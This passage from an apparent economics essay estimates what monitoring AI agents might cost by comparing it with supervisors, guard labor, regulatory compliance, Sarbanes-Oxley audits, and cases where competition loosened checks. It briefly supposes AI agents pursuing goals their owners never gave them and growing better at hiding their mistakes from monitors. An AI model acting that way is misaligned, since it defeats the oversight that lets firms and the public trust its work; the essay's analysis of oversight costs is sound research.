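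They checked the result against a 1980 survey by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in which workers reported their own authority. Under the broadest definition, 19.7% of the labor force were supervisors, meaning they had more than one subordinate and decided those people's tasks, tools or pace of work. A smaller group, 15.4%, could affect subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal. Only 10.6% had both kinds of authority, which is close to the estimate from job descriptions.

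Many of these people did not have a supervisor's job title. More than half of professionals and technicians had supervisory authority, as did two-fifths of craft workers, while 15% of managers had none. Counting supervisors by occupation therefore misses many people who supervise for part of the day, and it includes the whole working day of others as supervision.

Recent figures also depend on the definition. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 83.3% of civilian workers in 2025 had jobs that did not require them to supervise anyone, which leaves 16.7%, or about 25 million supervisors. The share of supervisors was 17.3% in 2024. The bureau's *About one in five workers have supervisory role* (2000) reports a higher share for 1997, but the survey it summarizes covered only full-time workers, and nearly half of the supervisors counted were team leaders.

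The European figure is higher still, at about 28% of employees in 15 countries. *The rise in the supervisory wage gap in Western Europe* (Rabensteiner and Guschanski, 2026) bases this figure on surveys from 2003 to 2022. It excludes public administration and anyone working 30 hours a week or less, and it counts anyone who supervises at least one person as a supervisor. Because of these differences, the figures don't reliably show that Europeans supervise more than Americans do.

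Changes in job titles can also create false trends. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* describes an analysis of census data showing that the number of supervisors has fallen since about 2000 while the number of managers has grown. Employers seem to have renamed many supervisor jobs as manager jobs, in some cases to avoid paying overtime, so the count of managers would rise even if nobody's duties changed.

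### Differences between countries

Bowles and Jayadev also compared 18 rich countries, but left out police and private guards because they had no comparable data on them. On this narrower measure, guard labor ranged from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to over a fifth in the United Kingdom and the United States. Spain and Greece were the other two countries in the top four. Sweden and the other social democratic countries had low levels.

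Greece and Spain had high totals largely because of unemployment, which was more than twice the US rate and has little to do with checking. The share of supervisors in the labor force is more relevant to AI monitoring, and it varies even more. It was 4.4% in Sweden and about three times that in the United States. For most countries, Bowles and Jayadev used a category that combines managers with legislators and senior officials, so differences in how countries give out job titles could explain part of the gap. They probably don't explain all of it, because in Wright's surveys 39.2% of American craft workers had supervisory authority, compared with 9.7% of Swedish ones.

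A different mix of industries is another possible explanation. Bowles and Jayadev tested it with a World Bank survey of 626 manufacturing firms in five African countries. Supervisors were 9.5% of employees in Zambian food processing and 1.8% in Ghanaian food processing. After adjusting for the mix of industries, supervisors' share of employees was still two and a half times as high in Zambia as in Ghana.

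A modern economy doesn't need a fixed ratio of checkers to workers. Firms in the same industry can operate with very different amounts of supervision, and countries can become rich with a lot of it or a little. But an American firm that cut its supervisors to the Swedish level might still lose money, because the conditions that let Swedish firms manage with fewer may not exist in the United States.

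Unpaid checking may be one of those conditions. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that people in Switzerland rely more on their peers to enforce rules, while Americans disturbed by a neighbor's party are more likely to call the police than the neighbor. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2007), they also say that pedestrians in Germany enforce the rules against jaywalking. A country with few paid guards may therefore still do a lot of guarding. Similarly, a firm's AI monitoring budget could understate how much its agents are checked, if the firm spends little because customers find the agents' mistakes for free.

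### Why some countries guard more

Countries with more unequal incomes have more guard labor. The correlation is 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, but the published chart contains only eight countries. The correlation for supervisors alone is 0.71. The two economists later reported that guard labor is also more common in countries with more political conflict and less common in those whose political systems have more legitimacy.

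They do not claim that these relationships are causal. Inequality could create resentment that leads employers to supervise more, but heavy supervision could also hold down wages and so increase inequality. Petach and Wilson find some support for the second possibility within the United States, where ordinary workers' wages fall as the share of supervisors rises. They also find more guard labor in places with greater inequality, weaker unions and more racial animosity.

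In *Inequality and guard labor, or prohibition and guard labor?*, Kufenko and Geloso (2017) propose that the war on drugs damaged institutions and trust, which forced businesses to spend more on supervising workers and protecting themselves. They present this as an addition to the inequality explanation. The United States is extreme on so many of these factors that comparing a few rich countries can't show which matters most.

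The explanations do agree that people need more watching when they have less reason to cooperate. AI agents have no grievances about pay, but they can pursue goals that their owners never gave them. If developers made agents that reliably wanted what their owners wanted, firms would need less monitoring for the same level of safety, and a low *m* would not be a concern.

In Bowles and Jayadev's model, supervision gets more work out of employees, and they complain only that employers use more of it than is good for the economy. Econlib objects to classing supervisors as guards. It argues that if supervisors only took output from the people who produce it, firms with fewer supervisors would make more money, and workers would leave to become their own bosses. This is not a strong objection to Bowles and Jayadev's view, because they agree that supervision is useful to the firm.

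### The transaction sector

Bowles and Jayadev suggest deducting the cost of guard labor from national income, much as accountants deduct the wear on machines. Wallis and North had considered a similar adjustment for transaction costs, a much larger category, and rejected nearly all of that adjustment in *Should Transaction Costs be Subtracted from Gross National Product?* (1988).

Their category, the transaction sector, covers the resources people use to make and enforce exchanges rather than to turn inputs into products. A home buyer's transaction costs include the lawyer's fee and the time spent looking at other houses, because the seller receives neither. Firms also have these costs internally. If Henry Ford could have built every car himself, he would not have needed foremen and inspectors to make sure other people built them properly.

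Wallis and North count everything spent on trade, finance, insurance and real estate, except housing itself. For other private industries, they count the pay of managers, foremen, clerks, sales staff, guards and similar workers, and they make a comparable estimate for government. The results are percentages of US gross national product (GNP):

| Part of the transaction sector | 1870 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
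| Wholesale and retail trade | 16.14 | 18.25 |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 4.19 | 12.15 |
| Transaction workers in other private industries | 2.16 | 10.40 |
| Government | 1.70 | 5.86 |
| Total | 24.19 | 46.66 |

The total is far too broad to compare with AI monitoring, since much of it is shopkeeping and banking. Even the third row is largely office work. In the economy as a whole, clerks were nearly half of all transaction workers in 1970. Foremen, inspectors and guards, whose jobs come closest to monitoring, were about 8% of transaction workers that year. They made up 3.2% of all workers, up from 1.1% in 1900.

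Wallis and North argue that profit-seeking businesses incur most transaction costs, and would not do so without getting something in return. They were replying to the historian William Parker, who described these costs as "sheer, reckless, glorious spendthrift waste". They estimate that 56% of the transaction sector serves exchanges between firms. National accounts already treat most such spending as a cost of producing other goods, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Removing the whole sector would lower US growth between 1870 and 1970 from 3.50% to 3.18% a year, while removing only the part Wallis and North consider possibly misclassified would lower it to 3.47%.

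The transaction sector can grow because exchange has become cheaper. If the cost of an exchange halves and people make four times as many, total spending on exchange doubles, and its share of GNP rises unless GNP has at least doubled. The share also rises when a buyer who used to search for a house alone starts paying an agent, because the buyer's own time never appeared in the figures. Wallis and North therefore say that total transaction costs may or may not have risen over the century, although the paid part clearly rose. They attribute its growth mainly to specialization, larger firms and a bigger role for government.

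Spending can be worthwhile for each side and still leave the two worse off together, so the argument that firms wouldn't pay for something useless is reasonable but incomplete. Wallis and North themselves give the example of a seller who paints a house to hide its defects, which forces the buyer to spend more on inspecting it. Both act sensibly, but the extra inspection only undoes the effect of the paint.

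For AI, this makes a rising overhead ratio hard to interpret. If checks became cheaper, a bank might let agents approve loans, which requires closer monitoring than summarizing documents. The bank's *m* could rise because monitoring had improved enough to make this new work possible, or because the agents had become better at hiding their mistakes.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Besides checking work, foremen solve technical problems and team leaders show others how to do their tasks. Bowles and Jayadev think training and problem-solving might explain why rich countries rely more on supervisors relative to unemployment. In countries with incomes above $10,000 a head, supervisors outnumber the unemployed by 20%, while poorer countries have only half as many supervisors as unemployed people. Firms that use AI agents also need people to set goals and coordinate the work, but paying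 them is a cost of using AI, not of monitoring it.

The correction for these other duties could be large. Suppose that 16.7% of workers are supervisors and earn 10% more than the rest, as in an earlier US estimate cited by Rabensteiner and Guschanski. Their total pay then equals 22% of everyone else's. The human equivalent of *m* is 11% if they spend half their time checking work and acting on what they find, and 2.2% if they spend a tenth of it that way. None of these studies measured how supervisors divide their time, so the number of supervisors gives an upper limit more than an estimate.

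Counting workers also leaves out equipment. Bowles and Jayadev had no data on the people who make locks and security systems, and they did not count those who made the trip recorders that trucking companies installed. Countries therefore spend more on all forms of checking than their labor figures suggest. AI monitoring will consist largely of software, so it resembles the omitted equipment more than the labor that was counted.

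Better equipment may not make human supervisors cheaper. Rabensteiner and Guschanski find that supervisors in Western Europe earned about 15% more than comparable workers in 2003, and that the gap had grown by another 6.8 percentage points by 2022. It grew more in industries that made more use of digital tools to monitor employees. One explanation they offer is that these tools weaken the bargaining position of workers whose output is easy to track, while supervisors' own work remains hard to observe. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that automated monitors will reduce the pay of the people who review their alerts.

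Taxes fund soldiers and police, so a firm can't undercut its domestic rivals by declining to pay its share. The US military took up 5.4% of the labor force in 1966, which is evidence of what a country will bear collectively when it feels threatened, but a poor guide to what firms would spend voluntarily. Supervisors are better evidence of that, because competing firms hire them without a law requiring it. But firms hire them mostly to protect their own profits, so their numbers reflect what is most profitable for the firm and are little evidence of how much more it would spend to protect strangers.

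The survival of heavily guarded countries doesn't mean that a heavily monitored firm would survive. A country that needs more guards has fewer people left to produce things, so its incomes are lower than they could have been, but its firms can still sell abroad because wages and exchange rates adjust. Neither adjustment helps a firm that spends more on monitoring than a local rival, because both firms hire from the same labor market and sell in the same currency.

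## How much firms spend on compliance and internal control

A rule that makes every firm pay for monitoring removes the advantage of skipping it, at least among firms in the same country. The amount firms spend on complying with government rules is therefore good evidence of what they can afford when their rivals have to pay too. In the United States, this spending averages between 1% and 4% of a firm's wages, depending on what counts as compliance.

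### Compliance as a share of wages

Few firms keep separate accounts of what they spend on following rules. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, worked it out from job descriptions instead:

1. They took 19,636 task descriptions from O*NET, a government database of occupations, and searched them for words such as "regulation" and "statutes". After removing false matches by hand, such as "codes" in computer programming, they had 829 tasks.
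2. They gave each of these tasks a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it relates to regulation.
3. They averaged the scores of all the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to the more important tasks. Compliance officers scored highest, at 34.3%.
4. They applied the occupation scores to survey data from about 1.2 million workplaces, which show how many people each one employs in each occupation and at what wage.

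A workplace's compliance share is then

sum of (occupation score × employees × wage) ÷ total wages

Suppose a firm has two compliance officers who earn $80,000 each and 98 other employees who earn $50,000 each and score 1%. The firm's compliance share is 2.1%, and counting only the compliance officers would miss nearly half of that, which comes from the other 98 employees.

For 2002–14, the average firm's share was 1.34% on the strictest definition and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax compliance and gives more weight to loosely related tasks. The national total for 2014 was $79 billion on the strictest definition and $239 billion on the broad one, which also covers law firms and others that sell compliance services. Adding equipment brings the broad total to $289 billion, compared with the $353 billion that businesses paid in income taxes that year.

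On the strict definition, compliance spending rose slowly, from 1.49% of all wages in 2002 to 1.59% in 2014. But it fell as a share of national income, because after inflation it grew by about 1% a year, half as fast as GDP.

In the hypothetical firm used earlier to compare units, wages were a third of total costs, so 1.34% to 3.33% of wages is 0.4% to 1.1% of total costs. Much of this spending pays for tax returns and other paperwork, so checking anyone's work accounts for an even smaller share.

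Trebbi and colleagues tested their measure against known changes in the law. In 2005, Congress exempted oil and gas producers from some environmental rules, and their compliance share dropped sharply compared with related industries. It rose again after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill led to stricter rules. The drop suggests these firms had been spending more on compliance than they would have chosen to, as the pessimistic view predicts.

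The measure leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, structures such as reinforced walls, the one-time cost of learning the rules, and profits lost when regulation discourages an investment. In industry surveys, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in the securities industry and 8.7% in manufacturing. But these are averages, and small firms are more likely than large ones to leave compliance to an outside accountant, so the measure probably understates what small firms pay.

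The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* cites an estimate by the finance researcher Joseph Kalmenovitz that between 1980 and 2020, people spent 292 billion hours on forms required by federal rules, equivalent to 3.2% of all working hours in an average year.

Kalmenovitz's paperwork estimate of 3.2% is close to the broad 3.33%, but it covers only federal forms and relies on regulators' forecasts of how long each form takes. Those forecasts include the time households spend on their income taxes, which was 2.7 billion of the Treasury's 6.74 billion hours in 2011. If Kalmenovitz's total includes that time, the figure for firms is below 3.2%. When Trebbi and colleagues excluded household tax time, their strict measure was about half of the hours regulators had forecast, and their broad measure was 121% of those hours.

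### Which firms pay the most

Under the strict definition, compliance costs are about 1.1% of wages in the smallest firms and 1.67% in firms with around 500 employees. The share falls in larger firms. Relative to wages, firms with around 500 employees spend 18% more on compliance than the largest firms do.

Small firms might pay less because they are exempt from many rules, or because inspectors seldom visit them and they don't bother to comply. The model that Trebbi and colleagues use allows for both. A firm chooses its compliance staff to minimize

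wage × staff + probability of inspection × (legal requirement ÷ staff)

where the second term is the expected fine. The cheapest number of staff is the square root of (probability of inspection × legal requirement ÷ wage). Doubling either the requirement or the chance of an inspection therefore raises the number of compliance staff by 41%.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers identified which tasks firms expand when regulators add requirements and which they expand when regulators hire more enforcement staff. The tasks that expand with added requirements account for 97% of the difference between the smallest firms and those with around 500 employees. So small firms seem to pay less mainly because the law requires less of them.

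Above 500 employees, firms spend proportionally less on compliance as they grow, because of economies of scale. Large firms can afford specialists, who handle compliance more efficiently. Specialists do nearly three times as large a share of the compliance work at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50.

These differences affect competition more than the average does. The gap between the smallest firms and the mid-sized ones is 0.57% of wages, or about 0.2% of total costs for a firm whose wages are a third of its costs. A rule that applies to all domestic firms can be expensive and still leave them with nearly equal costs. But foreign rivals may face lighter rules and so have lower compliance costs.

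Some industries pay far more than the average. Finance shows the same rise and fall with firm size as the whole economy, but even very large banks can face heavy costs. Trebbi and colleagues quote a letter to shareholders in which JPMorgan Chase's chief executive wrote that the bank would add 13,000 employees for regulation, compliance and control between 2012 and 2014. The new staff alone were about 5% of the bank's workforce, which was roughly 250,000 at the time.

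Investment funds and trusts spend 3.3% of their labor costs on compliance, chemical manufacturers 2.3%, and bus, taxi and other ground transportation firms 3.9%, according to NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* (2023). The transportation figure may be partly inflated, because the method can count following safety rules as a compliance task even when it is just part of driving a bus well.

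Firms in the same industry also differ a lot. The median workplace spends less than 1% of its wages on compliance, while one in 200 spends more than 10%. Industry explains only 36% of the variation and location almost none. Some of the rest is probably survey error, but the error would have to be large to rule out that competitors have quite different compliance costs.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

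Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the closest large precedent for a law that makes firms monitor themselves. Congress passed the act in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 404 concerns internal control over financial reporting, which means a company's procedures for preventing and detecting errors and fraud in its accounts. One example is a rule that the employee who enters a payment can't also approve it.

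Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess these controls each year and publish the result. Staff document the controls, test them and correct faults. If managers find even one "material weakness", a flaw that could let a major error through, they can't call the controls effective.

Under 404(b), the company's outside auditor must also examine the controls and give an opinion on them, called an attestation. The auditor tests whether the controls are well designed and work as intended. These tests include many controls that an ordinary audit of the accounts would not cover. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work.

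### What section 404 costs

The best recent figures come from GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and regulation for Congress. For companies' internal costs it relies on a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, with more than 500 respondents:

| Companies | Average internal cost per year |
|---|---|
| One location | $0.7 million |
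| Ten or more locations | $1.6 million |
| Revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion | $1 million to $1.3 million |
| Revenue above $10 billion | $1.8 million |

If the lower figure in the third row is for a company with $1 billion of revenue and the higher figure is for one with $10 billion, the larger company has ten times the revenue but spends only 30% more. The cost falls from 0.1% of revenue to 0.013%.

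The auditor's share of the cost is harder to isolate, because auditors charge one fee for examining both the accounts and the controls. GAO therefore looked at 98 companies that had recently lost an exemption from attestation. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid their auditors to start early. They rose by a median of another $47,000 the year after. The sample doesn't represent all public companies.

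Some companies face much larger increases. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. At a 2025 hearing, Representative Ann Wagner said that attestation can cost small companies more than $1 million a year (Ho, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). That may be true of a few companies, but the figure is more than four times GAO's median.

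These figures allow a rough estimate of the overhead ratio. Suppose a company with $1 billion of revenue spends 1% of it, or $10 million, on accounting, and $1 million on internal controls, excluding auditors' fees. Those fees made up almost half of the total cost of section 404 in a 2013 survey cited by GAO, so the company's total might be $2 million. That is 20% of its accounting spending, the same as OpenAI's overhead for monitoring its agents, but only 0.2% of its revenue, because accounting is a small part of what it spends.

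### How the costs changed

Companies paid most in the first years. Research that GAO reviewed found that between 2004 and 2007, audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year a company first came under the attestation rule, and by about 8% for companies already under it. In 2007 the oversight board replaced its standard with one that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary, and by 2013 costs had fallen for companies of all sizes. GAO found a 13% increase for 2019–23. That figure comes from a different sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that auditors and companies had learned to do the work more cheaply.

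Internal costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023 in Protiviti's surveys, which would be a fall of about a fifth after inflation. Protiviti attributes this to outsourcing and offshoring. As with Anthropic's classifiers, initial costs were a poor guide to later ones.

GAO's sample showed no significant change in audit fees from 2019 to 2023, but a member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the auditor's hours testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, which raised the audit fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. Company executives and auditors blamed the oversight board's inspections, which they said required more documentation. The board replied that neither its standard nor its approach had changed. Such a large rise is probably not typical, but it suggests that the cost of a monitoring rule depends on how auditors interpret it as well as on its text.

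### What the checks catch

The evidence on benefits is weaker than the evidence on costs. In one study that GAO reviewed, auditors had given an adverse opinion on the controls of only 34% of companies whose accounts later turned out to be wrong. They had given the other 66% a favorable opinion, which they revised once the problem was public. Attestation may also prevent errors by making companies more careful, but a count of missed errors doesn't measure that effect.

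Comparing companies with and without attestation can't isolate its effect, because size and age also affect how often companies have to make major corrections to their accounts. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of the smallest public companies, which were exempt, had to make one each year. The rate was 2.7% for mid-sized companies under the rule and 1.5% for the largest. It was 4.0% among exempt "emerging growth companies", most of them young.

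Exempt companies can still buy attestation, and they would have a reason to if it reassured investors enough to pay for itself. GAO cites several studies in which investors demanded better terms from emerging growth companies, which disclose less. But the companies told regulators that they preferred to spend the money on research and hiring. For many of them, an auditor's opinion on their controls is evidently not worth the price.

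### Who is exempt

All public companies still have to make the management assessment. The exemptions cover only the auditor's part and have been widened several times. They mostly depend on a company's public float, the value of its shares held by outside investors.

| Year | Change to the attestation rule |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The rule takes effect for companies with a float of $75 million or more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postpones it for smaller ones |
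| 2010 | Congress permanently exempts companies with a float below $75 million |
| 2012 | Congress exempts emerging growth companies for up to five years. The current revenue limit is $1.235 billion |
| 2020 | The SEC exempts companies with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million |
| 2026 | The SEC proposes to exempt companies with a float below $2 billion and all companies in their first five years of public reporting |

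Exemptions based on size give companies a reason to stay small. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates the cost of the rules from how companies cluster just below the size thresholds. It puts the total cost of disclosure and governance rules, of which section 404 is only one, at 4.1% of market value for the median public company. Market value reflects profits for many years ahead, so this figure isn't comparable with annual shares of wages or revenue. The paper also finds that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

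The SEC's 2026 proposal rests largely on the hope that cheaper compliance will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. A company would have to obtain an attestation only after it had a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and had been reporting publicly for at least 60 months. Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, report that about 60% of the companies now under the rule would become exempt. The SEC would class about a fifth of public companies as large, and these account for about 93.5% of total public float, so most of the market by value would still need attestations.

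The five-year condition would exempt some very large companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who commented on the proposal, cites GE Vernova, an energy company with 75,000 employees and a public float of $144 billion. GE Vernova separated from General Electric less than five years ago and already obtains an attestation. An accountant quoted in Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* expects that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would also be exempt for 60 months if they went public.

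Accounting firms want to keep the SEC audit rule. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that they stand to lose more than $400 million in fees. Georgiev puts the number of newly exempt companies at about 1,600, so the loss is about $250,000 per company. This is close to GAO's median of $219,000, which suggests that both figures are about right.

The SEC acknowledges that attestation improves both companies' accounts and managers' assessments, as Perry and colleagues note. If so, the exemption would count as erosion, but it could be worthwhile if the savings exceeded the harm. The proposal was still pending in September 2026.

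The pressure for this change comes from a kind of competition, since a company can avoid the rule by staying private. The investor group Better Markets told Ho that companies stay private because they can now raise unlimited money without going public. The finding by Ewens and colleagues supports that view more than the SEC's. A monitoring rule can evidently lose political support over its effect on competition even when the measured effect is small.

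### Fixed costs and large incumbents

Section 404 weighs most on small companies because much of its cost is fixed. A company needs to document its controls, train staff and pay an auditor to plan the tests whether it makes a thousand sales or a million. Its cost as a share of revenue is roughly

fixed cost ÷ revenue + variable cost per dollar of revenue

and the first term shrinks as the company grows. Exempting small companies removes the most painful cases at little cost in coverage, as long as the harm a company can do also grows with its size.

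AI monitoring has fixed costs too, such as setting up the system, writing the rules for alerts and keeping someone on call. Suppose a law requires monitoring that costs $500,000 a year plus 2% of AI spending, and AI makes up 20% of each firm's costs before monitoring:

| AI spending per year | *m* | Increase in total costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 52% | 10.4% |
| $10 million | 7% | 1.4% |
| $1 billion | 2.05% | 0.4% |

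The smallest firm would lobby hard for an exemption, and legislators would probably grant one. An exemption is riskier for AI than for accounting. Investors in a small firm with false accounts can lose no more than they put in, but a small firm's agents can break into systems far larger than its own. Exemptions from AI monitoring would make more sense if they depended on what a firm's agents can do rather than on its revenue.

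The largest firm in the table might welcome the law. All three firms had the same costs before it, and the law gives the largest a cost advantage of about 1% over the middle firm and 10% over the smallest. Even if its profits fell a little at first, it could gain customers as smaller rivals raised their prices or closed. Large incumbents therefore have a reason to tolerate a monitoring rule, and sometimes to ask for one.

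Large firms can afford compliance rules more easily than small ones can, but they won't necessarily defend them. There is some evidence for this from regulation in general. After Donald Trump's unexpected election victory in 2016, which investors took as a sign of lighter regulation, shares of the most heavily regulated companies rose more than others, according to work summarized by the Kenan Institute. Investors evidently thought these companies would gain more from lower costs than they would lose to new competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents both large and small companies, has also campaigned against attestation.

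Small firms could avoid most of the fixed cost by buying monitoring from a supplier that spreads it over many customers. If one system with a fixed cost of $5 million served 1,000 firms that each spend $1 million on AI, each firm's share would be $5,000, or 0.5% of its AI spending. Adding the 2% variable cost brings *m* to 2.5%, close to what the largest firm pays. AI developers are well placed to supply this kind of monitoring, and Anthropic already does so with auto mode. But a fault in the shared system would expose all 1,000 firms at once.

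## When competition has cut monitoring

A firm that sells monitoring has to keep its customers, and some customers prefer a lenient monitor to a strict one. Vehicle emissions testing and credit rating both have enough data to measure whether competition makes monitors more lenient. There is less evidence on firms that monitor their own work, and it comes largely from official inquiries into Boeing and the US freight railroads.

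### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets the price of a test, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing more cars. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, counting each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks.

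Garages passed 93% of cars and failed 7%. After adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood, Bennett and colleagues found that each additional nearby rival raised a garage's pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. That means one more rival led garages to pass a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

Garages care about this because they also sell repairs, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee spends more than $2,200 a year on service and repairs, about half of which is gross margin, and the test fee is trivial by comparison.

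The test rules suggest that cheating, rather than differences between neighborhoods, explains the higher pass rates in busy areas. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets several indicators, which take a lot of driving to set again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars can have only one, so erasing the codes works much better on older cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones. Differences between neighborhoods would probably have affected newer cars too.

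Rivals also had no clear effect on the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around. The comparison with garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, is less convincing. Their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbor, which suggests that fleets in busy areas differ from other fleets in some way the study didn't capture.

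New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They also started out stricter, by almost one percentage point, so the estimates imply that a new garage becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five rivals nearby.

Competition from nearby garages accounts for only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A garage with no rivals within two blocks still has rivals across town, so the total effect of competition is probably larger than Bennett and colleagues' estimate, but nobody knows by how much.

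The leniency persisted even though New York audited every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licenses, about 1.5% of the total.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the American market. Then the share of corporate bond ratings issued by Fitch, a smaller agency, rose in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn (2011) could compare industries in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

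When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points higher, the two older agencies' ratings were higher by an amount equivalent to raising one firm in five by one notch, such as from A− to A. Adjusting for each firm's finances and permanent characteristics reduced the effect to one firm in nine and left it only weakly significant.

The ratings also seemed to become less informative. In one analysis, firms with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely as firms with high ratings to default within three years where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large.

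Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is reputation. An agency that expects large profits for years to come has good reason to protect its reputation, and a new rival weakens that reason by reducing those profits. Shleifer's argument about rents is similar, except that his firms spend their rents on ethical conduct they value for its own sake.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had anticipated this kind of objection. They showed that Fitch did not grow faster where borrowing or profits were growing, and they repeated the analysis with market shares predicted from 1995 data alone. The disagreement is about whether such checks are enough, and it also bears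 on the figures on defaults, which rest on comparisons between industries too.

The evidence from government credit ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. It also reports that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The emissions study is much stronger evidence than the ratings research because it traces the effect to a particular way of cheating.

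Competition can also improve monitoring. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found better ratings of insurance companies after S&P challenged the dominant agency, and benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly and soon learn whether a short-term prediction was right. Bond investors get ratings for free and may wait ten years or more to learn whether they were accurate.

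Neither the emissions study nor the credit-rating studies measured spending on monitoring. Drivers in New York paid the same fee for a lenient test as for a strict one. Similarly, the overhead ratio *m* does not measure how strict monitoring is, since an AI developer could pay a lenient auditor as much as a strict one.

### Boeing's inspectors

Boeing has traditionally had inspectors check mechanics' finished work. In early 2019 it planned to cut up to 900 inspector jobs over two years, as Gates reported in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*. The company wanted to redesign tasks and rely less on a second person to find mistakes.

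In a January 2024 letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft manufacturers, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that the program had removed thousands of inspections from each airplane and eliminated 900 inspector positions, leaving mechanics to verify their own work (Cantwell, 2024). Her account is not the finding of an inquiry, but the number of positions matches the plan.

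The savings were small relative to the price of an airplane. If each inspector cost $150,000 a year, 900 of them would cost $135 million a year. Boeing was making up to 52 of its 737s a month in 2018. Even if all 900 inspectors had worked on that model, Boeing would have saved about $220,000 per airplane, and a 737 sells for tens of millions.

An FAA audit in 2000 had already found inadequate inspection at Boeing and led the company to add hundreds of inspectors, according to The Herald. In 2015 Boeing settled further complaints about its manufacturing controls and accepted five years of probation, with up to $24 million in additional penalties if it failed to make the improvements it had promised. It planned the inspector cuts while still on probation. Under the savings assumed above, Boeing would save more than the maximum penalty within three months.

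Boeing had data to support its plan. Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* describes an internal chart on which defects per airplane fell by 20% between 2017 and 2018, with only one model getting slightly worse. If the chart was accurate, some inspections may have been unnecessary. But several inspectors said that managers had pressed them to have defects fixed without recording them. Defect counts that come from inspectors are a poor basis for deciding whether a company needs inspectors, particularly if the managers who want the cut can influence the counts.

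On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) records minor injuries to one flight attendant and seven passengers. Its investigators never found the four bolts that should have kept the plug from moving upward.

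NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for workers to follow its process for removing parts. The NTSB did not blame the inspector cuts. Workers had opened the plug at the factory without recording it, so nobody knew there was a job to inspect. With 900 more inspectors, Boeing might still have missed it, or someone might have noticed the missing bolts in passing. There is no way to know which.

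Investigators did find signs that speed mattered. According to OPB (2025), only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever removed such a plug, and that person was on vacation at the time. A door installer told investigators that nobody had ordered him to take shortcuts but everyone felt pressure to keep the line moving.

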